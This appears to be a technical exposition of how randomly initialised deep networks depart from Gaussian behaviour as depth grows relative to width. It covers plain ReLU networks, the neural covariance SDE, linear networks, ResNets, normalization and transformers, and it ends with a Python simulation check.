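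ReLU leaves every activation vector with only non-negative entries, which tends to bring different vectors closer together. In the infinite-width limit, the angle follows

$$\cos\theta_{\ell+1}=\frac{\sin\theta_\ell+(\pi-\theta_\ell)\cos\theta_\ell}{\pi}.$$

For small angles this is $\theta_{\ell+1}\approx\theta_\ell-\theta_\ell^2/(3\pi)$, so the angle eventually decays like $3\pi/\ell$. Perpendicular inputs are about 0.16 radians apart after 50 layers.

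At finite width, the decay is eventually exponential. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, derived how far $\ln\sin^2\theta$ falls on average from one layer to the next. In a wide network with a small angle, the drop is about

$$\frac{2\theta}{3\pi}+\frac2n .$$

The first term is the infinite-width effect. The second comes from a lost dimension:

1. When the angle is tiny, almost every unit is either on for both inputs or off for both. The layer then acts like a linear map onto its $K\approx n/2$ active units.
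2. Split the second activation vector into a part along the first vector and a small perpendicular part. The Gaussian weights send the first vector and the perpendicular part to independent directions in $K$ dimensions.
3. Only the component perpendicular to the new first vector contributes to the new angle, and that component has $K-1$ dimensions.

So $\sin^2\theta$ is multiplied by a ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, one with $K-1$ degrees of freedom and the other with $K$. The logarithm of this ratio has mean about $-1/K=-2/n$ and variance about $4/K=8/n$, which is also the variance that Jakub and Nica found. (Their full formula for the second term contains further corrections of order $1/n^2$, and at width 100 it gives 0.029 per layer. The chi-squared ratio gives 0.021, so plain $2/n$ is the better choice for very small angles.)

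Jakub and Nica simulated 5,000 networks of width 256, with two inputs 0.1 radians apart. After 30 layers, the infinite-width formula gives an angle of 0.076 in every network. With the finite-width term, the typical angle is about 0.068. The infinite-width formula's larger error is that it predicts no spread, whereas about two thirds of networks should have angles between 0.044 and 0.10, and in roughly one in six the angle has grown. Jakub and Nica's predicted distribution, which uses a Gaussian step for $\ln\sin^2\theta$ at each layer, was statistically indistinguishable from the simulated one at layer 30.

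The two rates differ much more in deeper networks. The finite-width term becomes larger than the infinite-width one when $\theta$ falls below $3\pi/n$, after about $n$ layers. At width 100 and depth 1,000, the infinite-width angle is about 0.009, but the typical angle is of order $10^{-6}$.

In the joint limit, the angle between any two inputs tends to zero. The differences in length that the early layers introduce also become negligible as the width grows, because those layers are few and each contributes only order $1/\sqrt n$. Apart from a constant, output $i$ of a plain ReLU network is therefore approximately

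$$z_i(x)\approx\|x\|\;S\;G_i ,$$

where $S$ is a lognormal scale shared by all inputs and outputs, and the $G_i$ are independent Gaussians that don't depend on the input. All inputs of the same length get nearly the same output. Depth thus breaks the Gaussian claim through $S$ and leaves almost nothing of the function's dependence on the direction of the input.

To check whether this affects training, Jakub and Nica also trained 45 architectures ten times each on three image datasets. Architectures with a smaller predicted angle tended to reach lower test accuracy. Training lasted only one pass through the data, and the architectures differed in depth and width, so the experiment doesn't isolate the angle as the cause. It does support their suggestion of using the angle to screen out bad designs before training.

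Collapse isn't inevitable for other activation functions. Dunbar and Aaronson, in *Wide Neural Networks at Initialization can be Random Functions*, studied networks without biases whose weight variance keeps each pre-activation variance at 1. To leading order in $1/n$, they proved that the correlation between different inputs decays exponentially to zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero under a standard Gaussian. (Inputs that are multiples of each other are an exception.)

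Tanh satisfies this condition, but ReLU and GELU don't. For tanh, a small correlation is multiplied by about 0.93 at each layer. However, finite-width corrections and small differences between inputs both grow from layer to layer, so deeper networks need more width. Dunbar and Aaronson conjecture that the width must increase exponentially with depth for the outputs to be nearly independent Gaussians.

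### The Neural Covariance SDE

Li and colleagues keep the angles between inputs to a ReLU network from collapsing by making the activation function closer to linear as the width grows. Their *shaped* ReLU has slope $1+c_+/\sqrt n$ for positive values and $1+c_-/\sqrt n$ for negative ones, and they adjust the weight variance to preserve the average squared signal. With $c_+=0$, $c_-=-1$ and width 150, the two slopes are 1 and 0.92. One such layer is almost linear, but the small bends add up when the depth is comparable to the width.

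Measure depth by $t=\ell/n$, so that one layer takes a time $1/n$. In the joint limit, the covariance matrix $V$ then follows a *stochastic differential equation* (SDE), which specifies the average change over a short time $dt$, called the drift, and the random change around it, called the noise. The drift of $V_{ab}$ is

$$\sqrt{V_{aa}V_{bb}}\;\nu(\cos\theta_{ab})\,dt,\qquad \nu(r)=\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-r^2}-r\arccos r\Big),$$

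and the random changes in $V_{ab}$ and $V_{cd}$ have covariance

$$\big(V_{ac}V_{bd}+V_{ad}V_{bc}\big)\,dt .$$

The drift comes from the bend at zero and depends only on the difference between the slopes, because equal slopes make the network linear. For two different directions, $\nu$ is positive, so the bend increases their covariance. For a single input, $\nu(1)=0$, and the average squared signal stays constant.

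The noise comes from averaging over $n$ units instead of infinitely many, and it follows the usual formula for the covariance of products of Gaussians. The activation's bend is too slight to affect the noise, which is the same as in a linear network. In particular, $V_{aa}$ is lognormal with log-variance $2L/n$, compared with $5L/n$ for plain ReLU.

For two inputs, both effects are easier to see in the equation for the angle:

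$$d\theta=-\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\,\big(1-\theta\cot\theta\big)\,dt+\sin\theta\,dB .$$

The drift always reduces the angle $\theta$, at a rate proportional to $\theta^2$ when $\theta$ is small, like the infinite-width rate for plain ReLU. The noise has mean zero and shrinks as $\theta$ approaches 0, so an angle that gets close to 0 tends to stay there. The noise also shrinks near $\pi$, but the drift becomes very strong there and pushes the angle back. With equal slopes, only the noise remains, and an angle can get stuck near either end. The average angle then stays constant while the angle in a typical network ends up near 0 or $\pi$, much as the mean squared signal stays constant while the typical signal vanishes.

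The power $1/\sqrt n$ is the only one that balances drift and noise. If the slopes differ from 1 by order $n^{-p}$, each layer contributes a drift of order $n^{-2p}$, so about $n$ layers contribute a total drift of order $n^{1-2p}$. Li and colleagues proved that for $p<\tfrac12$ all angles collapse immediately in the limit, provided the two slopes differ. For $p>\tfrac12$ the drift disappears and the limit is the same as for a linear network.

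The equation was tested on networks with width and depth 150, using slopes 1 and 0.92 and two inputs with an initial correlation $\cos\theta$ of 0.3. Keeping only the drift, as an infinite-width calculation does, gives a final correlation of about 0.38 for every network. The full equation predicts a wide spread, with roughly two thirds of networks between $-0.4$ and $0.9$. This predicted distribution closely matched the results from 8,192 simulated networks, including a strong skew that the drift alone misses. In a plain ReLU network of the same size, the correlation typically ends above 0.999.

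With more than two inputs, the pairwise laws don't determine the joint distribution, because the noise in one covariance depends on the others. No fixed covariance function can therefore describe the limit. But simulating the equation takes little computation, because the time step only has to be small compared with $L/n$, and its size doesn't depend on the width.

### Exploding and vanishing norms

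Smooth activation functions have a similar limit, but the average squared signal need not stay constant. Li and colleagues take a function with $\varphi(0)=0$ and $\varphi'(0)=1$ and replace it by $s\,\varphi(x/s)$ with $s=a\sqrt n$, which flattens its curvature near zero. For one input, the variance then follows

$$dV=\frac{A}{a^2}\,V(V-1)\,dt+\sqrt2\,V\,dB,\qquad A=\tfrac34\varphi''(0)^2+\varphi'''(0).$$

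If $A>0$, the drift increases a variance above 1 at a rate that grows like $V^2$. The variance then reaches infinity at a finite value of $L/n$ with positive probability. Li and colleagues proved that this never happens if $A\le0$.

Signals can still vanish in networks where they don't explode. When $V$ is small, its logarithm drifts at rate $-A/a^2-1$, so the typical signal dies out with depth whenever $A>-a^2$. Tanh has $A=-2$, so with $a=1$ the signal doesn't die out, and the long-run distribution of $V$ is exponential with mean $\tfrac12$. The output then has a Laplace distribution with kurtosis 6, which doesn't change as $L/n$ increases further.

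The condition also shows how to centre an activation function. Softplus, $\log(1+e^{x})$, is a smooth version of ReLU, and one can shift its input by $x_0$ before shaping. Its derivatives give

$$A=\frac{\tfrac74-e^{x_0}}{(1+e^{x_0})^2},$$

so explosions are impossible only for $x_0\ge\log\tfrac74\approx0.56$. (Li and colleagues print $\tfrac54$ in place of $\tfrac74$, which doesn't follow from the derivatives they list.) Earlier work had chosen a shift of about 0.41 by numerical optimization. By the corrected formula this is slightly on the unstable side, though with $a=1$ and an initial variance of 1 the chance of an explosion is only about 3%, however deep the network.

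### Joint laws for deep linear networks

For linear networks, the joint distribution has an exact formula at any depth, for any number of inputs and any number of outputs smaller than the width. Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning in Finite-Width Bayesian Deep Linear Networks with Multiple Outputs*, express it as a mixture of Gaussians. With weights of variance $1/n$ (and $1/n_0$ in the first layer), the covariance between output $i$ at $x_a$ and output $j$ at $x_b$ is

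$$\frac{x_a\cdot x_b}{n_0}\;Q_{ij},$$

where $Q$ is a random matrix with one row and column per output. It is built from $L$ independent *Wishart* matrices, which are matrix versions of the chi-squared variable. Each is the average of $n$ matrices $gg^\top$, with $g$ a standard Gaussian vector. If $U_\ell^\top U_\ell$ is the Wishart matrix of layer $\ell$, then $Q=(U_1\cdots U_L)^\top U_1\cdots U_L$.

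When there is only one output, $Q$ is a single number, the product of $L$ independent chi-squared variables, each divided by $n$. The output is therefore exactly the infinite-width Gaussian process multiplied by a random scale $\sqrt Q$ that is the same for every input.

This is compatible with angles that end near 0 or $\pi$. Given the last hidden layer, the outputs at two perpendicular inputs have a correlation near 1 in some deep networks and near $-1$ in others, and these cancel on average. In a ReLU network, the angles shrink only towards 0, so the correlations don't cancel in this way.

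When $L/n$ is large, all the outputs of a typical network are nearly multiples of one linear function. This happens because the weights have the same distribution when the network is reversed, so the angle between the linear functions that two outputs compute also follows the noise-only equation.

Nica and Ortmann's exact fourth cumulants show how strong the dependence is. For two perpendicular inputs, scaled so that each output has variance 1,

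$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(z_1(x_1)^2,z_2(x_2)^2\big)=\frac13\Big[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^L+2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^L-3\Big].$$

For small $L/n$ this is about $(L/n)^2$, so a first-order expansion in $1/n$ gives zero. When width and depth are both 32, the exact value is 1.56, and simulations of 65,536 networks confirmed the dependence. For a single output at the same two inputs, the shared scale gives a covariance of $(1+2/n)^L-1\approx5.96$.

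The exact formula also leads to the joint limit. *Proportional infinite-width infinite-depth limit for deep linear neural networks* (2024) proves that when $L/n$ tends to a positive constant, the limiting distribution is again a nontrivial mixture of Gaussians, and the outputs remain dependent. If $L/n$ tends to 0, the limit is Gaussian. For several inputs, *Wide neural networks with general weights* bounds the error of the Gaussian approximation by order $\sqrt{L/n}$, measured by the largest difference in probability over convex sets.

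No comparable exact law is known for ReLU networks with several inputs. *Wide neural networks with general weights* proves joint convergence to the Gaussian process for general activation functions with a bounded slope, but only if depth grows very slowly, as in its result for one input, and the slope and covariance matrix meet extra conditions.

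## Skip connections and normalization

Most deep networks used in practice have *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, and *normalization*, which rescales the signal at regular points. Both change the layer factor. The Gaussian approximation can break down with depth as fast as in a plain stack of layers, more slowly, or not at all, depending on how strong the skip connections are and where the signal is rescaled.

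A network with skip connections is a *residual network*, or ResNet, and the part that a connection bypasses is a *branch*. In *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, Li and colleagues analysed a fully connected ReLU version,

$$z^{(\ell)}=\alpha\,z^{(\ell-1)}+\lambda\sqrt{\tfrac2n}\;W^{(\ell)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^{(\ell-1)}\big),\qquad \ell=1,\dots,L,$$

where $W^{(\ell)}$ has independent standard Gaussian entries, $\alpha$ is the skip weight and $\lambda$ is the branch weight. One more random matrix turns the input into $z^{(0)}$, and another produces the output. With $\alpha=0$ and $\lambda=1$ this is a plain network with He initialization.

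### Skip connections of constant strength

Suppose first that $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ don't depend on the depth. Let $p=\lambda^2/(\alpha^2+\lambda^2)$ be the branch's share of the average squared signal after one layer. In terms of $p$, the formula of Li and colleagues for the accumulated log-variance is

$$\beta=\frac2n+\frac Ln\,\big(5p^2+4p(1-p)\big)=\frac2n+\frac Ln\,(4p+p^2).$$

The $2/n$ comes from the input matrix. To see where the rest comes from, take a signal of length 1 and scale the weights so that $\alpha^2+\lambda^2=1$. The squared length after the layer has three parts:

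- The skip connection contributes $\alpha^2$, which isn't random.
- The branch contributes a random amount with mean $\lambda^2$ and variance $5\lambda^4/n$, as in a plain layer.
- The cross term is twice the inner product of the skip signal and the branch output. It has mean zero and variance $4\alpha^2\lambda^2/n$.

At $\alpha=\lambda=1/\sqrt2$, the branch's share is one half and $\beta$ is about $2.25L/n$, compared with $5L/n$ without skip connections. The network could apparently be more than twice as deep before the Gaussian approximation fails.

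This is wrong for an ordinary ReLU ResNet, because $\beta$ is only part of the log-variance. The calculation assumes that the signal's direction is uniformly random and independent from layer to layer. That holds in a plain network, where each layer's fresh weights produce a new random direction, but a skip connection carries part of the old direction forward.

As a result, the layer factors are correlated. With equal weights, signals $k$ layers apart have a cosine similarity of about $2^{-k/2}$. If the positive entries of $z^{(\ell)}$ are unusually large, those of $z^{(\ell+1)}$ tend to be large too, and both branches then add more than usual. The factors of adjacent layers have a correlation of only about 0.22, but the correlations of all pairs together add about $3.2L/n$ to the log-variance. The total log-variance is about $5.4L/n$, slightly more than in a plain network.

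The direction is also slightly biased, an effect that Li and colleagues call *hypoactivation*: slightly fewer than half of the units are active. A branch adds randomness in proportion to the length of the signal's positive part. When that part is long the direction changes quickly, and when it is short the direction persists, so the network spends more of its layers in directions with a short positive part. In simulations with equal weights, the positive entries held on average $\tfrac12-0.88/n$ of the squared length, or 49.1% at width 100. (Expanding one layer's update to first order in $1/n$ gives a deficit of $0.86/n$, close to the simulated value.)

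A bias of order $1/n$ per layer adds up to order $L/n$, so it does not vanish in the joint limit. It lowers the mean of the logarithm by $0.88L/n$. With this shift and the extra variance, the mean squared output grows like $e^{0.7L/n}$, whereas it is constant in the infinite-width formula.

Evaluating the formulas for other branch shares shows when skip connections of constant strength help. The entries are the log-variance in units of $L/n$, for a deep network:

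| Branch share $p$ | $\beta$ alone | With correlation between layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no skip) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.4 |

An ordinary ReLU ResNet stays closer to Gaussian than a plain network only if the residual branch supplies less than about 44% of the squared signal. Even then, the log-variance grows in proportion to $L/n$, so the Gaussian approximation fails at any fixed width once the network is deep enough.

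### The conjecture and balanced networks

Li and colleagues prove without further assumptions that the output is a vector of independent Gaussians times a shared random scale. Their claim that this scale is lognormal in the joint limit, with the log-variance above, depends on a conjecture. The conjecture is that the mean and variance of the positive part's squared length, and its covariance between layers, match the values for uniformly random directions up to a relative error of order $1/n$, and that this error doesn't build up with depth.

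They supported the conjecture with simulations and a heuristic comparison to a Brownian motion that slows down in some regions of a sphere. In 2021 they presented proving it as an open problem. It is hard to prove because the width sets both the dimension of the sphere and the size of the steps.

Their *balanced* ResNet avoids the problem. Each unit in each layer receives a fixed random sign before training. Units with a plus sign use ReLU, and units with a minus sign use the flipped function $\max\{-t,0\}$. On average, a branch then receives half of the signal's squared length, whatever the signal's direction, and the random signs in one layer are independent of those in the next. Both corrections vanish, the log-variance equals $\beta$, and the theorem does not rely on a conjecture. When depth equals width and both are large, the kurtosis of an output is about 28 for the balanced network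 with equal weights, 450 for the plain network and 700 for the ordinary ResNet.

Li and colleagues checked the predictions on networks of width 100 with ten inputs and ten outputs, using three depths for each kind of ResNet. The predicted distributions of the output's squared length closely matched the simulated ones. The Gaussian limit was clearly off even at $L/n=0.1$, which is ten layers. Ten independent Gaussian outputs give the logarithm of their total squared length a variance of 0.22, and the ordinary ResNet's random scale already adds about 0.46 at that depth, which triples the variance.

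Balancing made little difference to training. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer convolutional ResNet reached 95.09% accuracy and its balanced version 95.08%. With 101 layers, the figures were 94.93% and 94.70%. Both architectures have far more units per layer than layers, so these results don't show whether balancing helps when $L/n$ is large.

### Branches that shrink with depth

Many ResNets keep the skip weight at $\alpha=1$. The average squared signal then grows by a factor of $1+\lambda^2$ at every layer, so it grows exponentially with depth if $\lambda$ is constant. Setting $\lambda^2=1/L$ keeps the total growth over $L$ layers to $(1+1/L)^L$, which is less than $e$.

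The same choice makes the log-variance roughly independent of depth. The branch share becomes $p=1/(L+1)$, so $L(4p+p^2)/n$ is about $4/n$, and $\beta$ is about $6/n$ with the input matrix included. Correlation between layers adds about $2.5/n$, for a total of about $8.5/n$. At width 100 that is about 0.085, whether the network has 50 layers or 5,000. This calculation is heuristic, because the version of the theorem that allows $\lambda$ to vary requires $\lambda$ to stay bounded away from zero.

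Hu and Huang have an exact result for a slightly different ResNet, in which every branch begins and ends with a weight matrix. The first matrix randomizes the direction before the ReLU acts, so the direction that the skip connection preserves no longer matters. The factors are then independent, and no conjecture is needed. With $m$ branches,

$$\|x_m\|^2\;\text{ has the same distribution as }\;\|x_0\|^2\prod_{i=1}^{m}\|e+V_i\|^2,$$

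where $e$ is any fixed vector of length 1 and $V_i$ is the random output of branch $i$ for an input of length 1.

Let $c_i$ be the mean squared length of $V_i$. Expanding one factor gives $1+2\,e\cdot V_i+\|V_i\|^2$. The middle term has variance $4c_i/n$, and the last term's variance is only of order $c_i^2$. If the number of branches goes to infinity while each $c_i$ goes to zero and their sum tends to $c$, the product therefore converges to

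$$e^{c}\exp\big(\mathcal N(-2c/n,\;4c/n)\big).$$

In this limit of many weak branches, the squared length is exactly lognormal at any fixed width, whereas a plain network's is exactly lognormal only in the joint limit. The log-variance depends on the branches' total strength $c$, not on their number.

Hu and Huang compared 1,000 random networks of width 100 and total strength 1 with this limit. A standard test rejected the lognormal at 5 and 20 branches but not at 100, where the $p$-value was 0.14. Much of the mismatch at small $m$ is in the mean. Five branches multiply the average squared length by $(1+\tfrac15)^5\approx2.49$, compared with $e\approx2.72$ in the limit.

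For an output that a final random layer produces, the kurtosis tends to $3e^{4c/n}$. The table compares this with plain ReLU networks, again for $c=1$:

| Width | Plain, $L=50$ | Plain, $L=500$ | Residual, 50 branches or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.9\times10^{9}$ | $3.3\times10^{88}$ | 4.5 |
| 100 | 34.4 | $1.2\times10^{11}$ | 3.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.85 | 36.3 | 3.01 |

A narrow ResNet stays non-Gaussian at any depth (first row), but adding layers no longer moves it further from Gaussian. Only increasing the width brings the kurtosis back to 3, the Gaussian value.

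The gradients are also stable. Hu and Huang bounded the moments of the neural tangent kernel at a single input by those of a lognormal whose log-variance is the sum of $4c/n$ and the log-variance of the most variable branch. For branches with one hidden layer of width 100 and $c=1$, the kernel's standard deviation is at most about a third of its mean, for any large number of branches. For a plain network with 50 hidden layers of the same width, the corresponding bound is 3.3 times the mean.

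### The diffusion limit at fixed width

Hayou (2022), in *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks*, studied what happens when the ReLU acts directly on the signal from the skip connection. The network has $\alpha=1$, weights of variance $1/n$ and branches scaled by $1/\sqrt L$, which corresponds to $\lambda^2=1/(2L)$. Each layer then changes the signal by an amount of order $1/\sqrt L$. As $L$ grows at fixed width, the small steps merge into a continuous random path. With $t=\ell/L$ running from 0 to 1, the path satisfies

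$$dX_t=\frac1{\sqrt n}\,\big\|\mathrm{ReLU}(X_t)\big\|\,dB_t,$$

where $B$ is an $n$-dimensional Brownian motion. The depth has dropped out of the equation.

At width 1 the equation has a simple solution. A signal that starts positive is lognormal from then on, and a signal that starts negative never changes, because the ReLU blocks the branch. At larger widths, the squared length of the activations satisfies

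$$\log\frac{\|\mathrm{ReLU}(X_t)\|^2}{\|\mathrm{ReLU}(X_0)\|^2}=\frac2{\sqrt n}\,\hat B_t+\frac1n\int_0^t(K_s-2)\,ds,$$

where $\hat B$ is a one-dimensional Brownian motion and $K_s$ is the number of positive units. The first term is Gaussian with variance $4t/n$. The second is random because $K_s$ is, so the length isn't exactly lognormal. In simulations of 5,000 networks with 100 layers, though, a Gaussian fitted the logarithm very well even at width 2.

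Because about half the units are positive, the formula also implies that the logarithm tends to drift down in very narrow networks and up in wider ones. Hayou puts the change in direction between widths 3 and 4.

In a plain ReLU network of fixed width, all the units of some layer eventually switch off at once. In the diffusion limit of a ResNet, this has probability zero unless all $n$ units are negative at the start, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$. The random steps shrink in proportion to the positive part of the signal, so the path never reaches the point where every unit is off. A ResNet of finite depth can still reach it, but the probability falls as layers are added, and if it happens, the skip connection preserves the last signal instead of replacing it with zero.

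The fixed-width limit depends on the activation function. Hayou constructed an activation function for which the limit at width 1 has a known distribution that is neither Gaussian nor lognormal.

### When the order of the limits stops mattering

In a plain network, sending the width to infinity before the depth gives a Gaussian, and sending the depth first gives zero. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, proved that the order makes no difference for ReLU ResNets with branches scaled by $1/\sqrt L$. They used the network of the diffusion limit and let the smaller of $n$ and $L$ go to infinity, with no condition on the ratio. A unit in the last layer then converges to a Gaussian of variance $e^{1/2}\|x\|^2/n_0$, different units become independent, and the 1-Wasserstein distance to the limit is at most

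$$C\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt L}\Big).$$

The constant depends only on the length of the input and its dimension $n_0$. The bound shrinks as depth increases, whereas the corresponding bound for a plain ReLU network was of order $\sqrt{L/n}$ and grew with depth.

The bound's depth term is probably loose. At infinite width, $L$ layers multiply the variance by $(1+\tfrac1{2L})^L$, which is already 1.61 at five layers and tends to 1.65 as $L$ grows. Hayou and Yang conjecture that a sharper bound would have a much smaller constant in front of $1/\sqrt L$.

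They also simulated 10,000 networks with width and depth both equal to 500. The last-layer units of the plain network had visibly heavy tails, while those of the ResNet were close to Gaussian. This agrees with the formulas, which give a kurtosis of about 430 for a plain network of this size and about 3.03 for a ResNet's output passed through a final random layer.

The covariance between inputs has a constant limit as well. Let $f$ be the function that takes $\cos\theta_\ell$ to $\cos\theta_{\ell+1}$ in an infinitely wide plain ReLU network. In the ResNet, the correlation $r$ between the signals of two inputs follows

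$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\tfrac12\big(f(r)-r\big).$$

With the scaling, two perpendicular inputs end with a correlation of about 0.14 in every network at any large depth, whereas in a plain network the correlation tends to 1. The Gaussian-process description therefore holds for several inputs too, without the shaped activation functions that plain networks need.

If the branches are scaled by $L^{-a}$, the signal explodes when $a<\tfrac12$, while for $a>\tfrac12$ the branches contribute nothing in the limit and the covariance stays as it was at the input. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, 2023) extends the covariance result to general sequences of branch weights, which can differ between layers as long as they keep the signal from exploding. This agrees with the role of the sum $c$ in Hu and Huang's result.

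### Normalizing each layer

Normalization fixes the length of a layer's vector, which would otherwise be random. *Layer normalization* subtracts the vector's mean across units and divides the result by its standard deviation, separately for each input. A simpler version only divides by the root mean square. Both produce a vector with squared length exactly $n$.

Suppose this happens just before each weight matrix, including the last one. The shared variance of the next layer is the weight variance times the squared length of the vector that enters. With weights of variance $C_W/n$, it equals $C_W$ in every network. For a single input and Gaussian weights, the outputs are therefore exactly Gaussian and exactly independent, at any width and any depth. (This ignores the rare ReLU layer whose units are all zero, which normalization can't rescale.)

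If root-mean-square normalization comes before the ReLU instead, the ReLU makes the length of the activation vector random again, but the next normalization removes that randomness. Only the randomness from the last ReLU reaches the output, so the kurtosis is $3\big(1+\tfrac3{n+2}\big)$ at any depth, or about 3.09 at width 100.

Dividing by the root mean square fixes the length of every vector in a plain ReLU network but doesn't change its direction, so the angle between the vectors for two inputs follows the same random path as it would without normalization. The output at each input is then exactly Gaussian, but the correlation between the outputs at two inputs, given the hidden layers, varies from network to network.

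Derivatives keep their random factors for the same reason, since the derivative of a normalized network measures how a tiny angle changes. Each wide layer adds $8/n$ to the log-variance of the squared angle. So for an input change perpendicular to the input, the squared length of the derivative at the last normalized layer is approximately lognormal with log-variance $8L/n$, compared with $5L/n$ without normalization. The increase comes from dividing the derivative by the signal's length, which is also random. At width 100 and depth 50, the derivative's squared length has a log-variance of about 4, while the output is exactly Gaussian.

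### Batch normalization

*Batch normalization* averages over the data instead of over the units. It shifts and rescales each unit's pre-activation to have mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of inputs. This fixes the average size of a unit's signal, but the signal from any one input can still vary.

Labatie studied its effect through the *normalized sensitivity* $\chi_\ell$, which is defined by adding a little noise to the inputs. It is the noise-to-signal ratio in layer $\ell$ divided by the same ratio at the input, with noise and signal both measured by their standard deviations. A value of 10 means that the noise has grown tenfold relative to the signal by layer $\ell$.

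Theorem 3 of Labatie splits the growth of $\chi$ in a wide layer of a network without skip connections into two factors, one from batch normalization and one from the ReLU. The ReLU factor lies between 1 and $\sqrt2$. The normalization factor tends to exceed 1 because normalization amplifies the units with the weakest signal, along with their noise.

Suppose two units have signal variances of 1.5 and 0.5, and both have a noise variance of 0.01. Before normalization, the total noise variance is 1% of the total signal variance. Normalization divides each unit's noise variance by its signal variance, which gives 0.67% for the first unit and 2% for the second, an average of 1.33%. The sensitivity therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.33}\approx1.15$.

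The theorem doesn't show that the product of the two factors stays above 1 by a fixed margin, so the evidence for exponential growth is experimental. Labatie passed CIFAR-10 images through random convolutional networks with 200 layers of width 512, and the sensitivity grew exponentially with depth. At the same time, the signal became concentrated in fewer directions, which made the signal strengths of different units more unequal and strengthened the effect of normalization.

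Batch normalization doesn't restore the Gaussian approximation either. In deep layers, a few inputs accounted for most of the variance of each unit. For inputs symmetric around the origin, Labatie deduces that the normalized pre-activation at any one input has mean 0 and variance 1 over random weights, but a fourth moment far above the Gaussian value of 3. The size of the dataset limits how large this moment can get, because the kurtosis across a batch can't exceed roughly the number of data points in it.

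Adding skip connections slows the growth dramatically. Theorem 4 assumes that every branch adds a signal of bounded variance and changes the sensitivity by a bounded factor. It then gives

$$C_1\,\ell^{\,\tau_1}\;\lesssim\;\chi_\ell\;\lesssim\;C_2\,\ell^{\,\tau_2}$$

with constants that don't depend on $\ell$, so the sensitivity grows like a power of the depth. After $\ell$ branches the skip path holds the sum of all their outputs, so the next branch contributes only about $1/(\ell+1)$ of the variance. Labatie calls this *dilution*. For ReLU networks, batch normalization inside the branches is what keeps their variance bounded.

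In the experiments, the sensitivity grew as a power of the number of branches, with exponent $\tau=\tfrac12(g^{2H}-1)$, where $H$ is the number of layers in a branch and $g$ is the average factor by which the first of these layers multiplies the sensitivity. If $g$ were 1.1 and each branch had two layers, 500 branches would raise the sensitivity by a factor of about 4, while the same 1,000 layers without skip connections would raise it by about $10^{41}$. In the actual networks, 500 branches changed the signal about as much as the first 15 layers of the version without skip connections, and the kurtosis of the pre-activations across images stayed close to 3.

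### Transformers

That last measurement concerns variation across images, not across random weights. For random weights, we can calculate the distribution exactly if layer normalization comes at the start of each branch:

$$y^{(\ell)}=y^{(\ell-1)}+W_2^{(\ell)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1^{(\ell)}N(y^{(\ell-1)})\big),$$

where $N$ denotes the normalization. Many transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain blocks of this form.

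For one input, $N(y)$ always has the same length, so $W_1N(y)$ has the same Gaussian distribution whatever happened in earlier layers. With He initialization and weights scaled so that each branch adds an average variance of 1 to every unit, the branch output is $\sqrt{F_\ell}\,g_\ell$, where $g_\ell$ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and $F_\ell$ is the layer factor of a plain ReLU network. The branch outputs add up, so the shared variance after $L$ branches is the starting variance plus the sum $F_1+\cdots+F_L$, whereas in a plain network it was the product of the factors.

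A sum of independent factors becomes relatively less random as it gets longer. The kurtosis is about

$$3\Big(1+\frac5{nL}\Big),$$

so in this architecture depth brings each unit closer to a Gaussian. At width 100 with 50 branches, the kurtosis is 3.003. The derivative still accumulates random factors, but dilution makes the later ones weaker. After a final normalization, and for an input change perpendicular to the input, its log-variance is roughly $\tfrac8n\log L$. That is about 0.31 in this example, compared with 4 for the normalized network without skip connections.

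The calculation extends to a complete transformer only when the input is a single *token*, the unit of text that such models process. An *attention* layer gives each token a weighted average of information from the tokens it attends to. With one token there is nothing to average, so the layer is a branch without a nonlinearity. With several tokens, the length of the average depends on the angles between their vectors, and these angles are random at finite width. Averaging also pulls the vectors towards each other, much as ReLU does with the vectors of different inputs. Shaped transformers limit this by keeping the matrix of averaging weights close to the identity, as shaped activation functions stay close to linear.

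## Checking a prediction by simulation

A short program can check the numerical predictions of the formulas for plain ReLU networks. The procedure below assumes He initialization, Gaussian weights and zero biases.

1. Choose a width $n$, a few depths $L$ and one input of length 1. Compute $\beta=5L/n$ for each depth.
2. Draw a fresh network, pass the input through it and record the logarithm of the squared signal length at the chosen layers. Repeat this for $N$ networks.
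3. Count the networks whose signal is exactly zero and leave them out of the logarithms.
4. Compare the mean and variance of the remaining logarithms with $-\beta/2$ and $\beta$.
5. Draw one output from each network, and compare the outputs with both the Gaussian and the normal-lognormal mixture.

In Python:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import norm, kstest
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
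n, N, depths = 100, 10_000, [10, 25, 50]

def one_network():
    a, total, record = np.ones(n) / np.sqrt(n), 0.0, []
    for layer in range(1, depths[-1] + 1):
        W = rng.normal(0, np.sqrt(2 / n), (n, n))
        a = np.maximum(W @ a, 0)
        length = np.linalg.norm(a)
        if length == 0:
            return record + [-np.inf] * (len(depths) - len(record))
        total += 2 * np.log(length)
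        a /= length                      # prevents underflow
        if layer in depths:
            record.append(total)
    return record

logs = np.array([one_network() for _ in range(N)])
for L, col in zip(depths, logs.T):
    ok = np.isfinite(col)
    print(L, "zeros", (~ok).sum(), "mean", col[ok].mean(), -2.5 * L / n,
          "variance", col[ok].var(), 5 * L / n)

beta = 5 * depths[-1] / n
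z = np.exp(logs[:, -1] / 2) * rng.standard_normal(N)
u = norm.ppf((np.arange(1000) + 0.5) / 1000)
sd = np.exp(-beta / 4 + np.sqrt(beta) / 2 * u)
mixture = lambda x: norm.cdf(np.asarray(x)[:, None] / sd).mean(axis=1)
print(kstest(z, norm.cdf).statistic, kstest(z, mixture).statistic)
```

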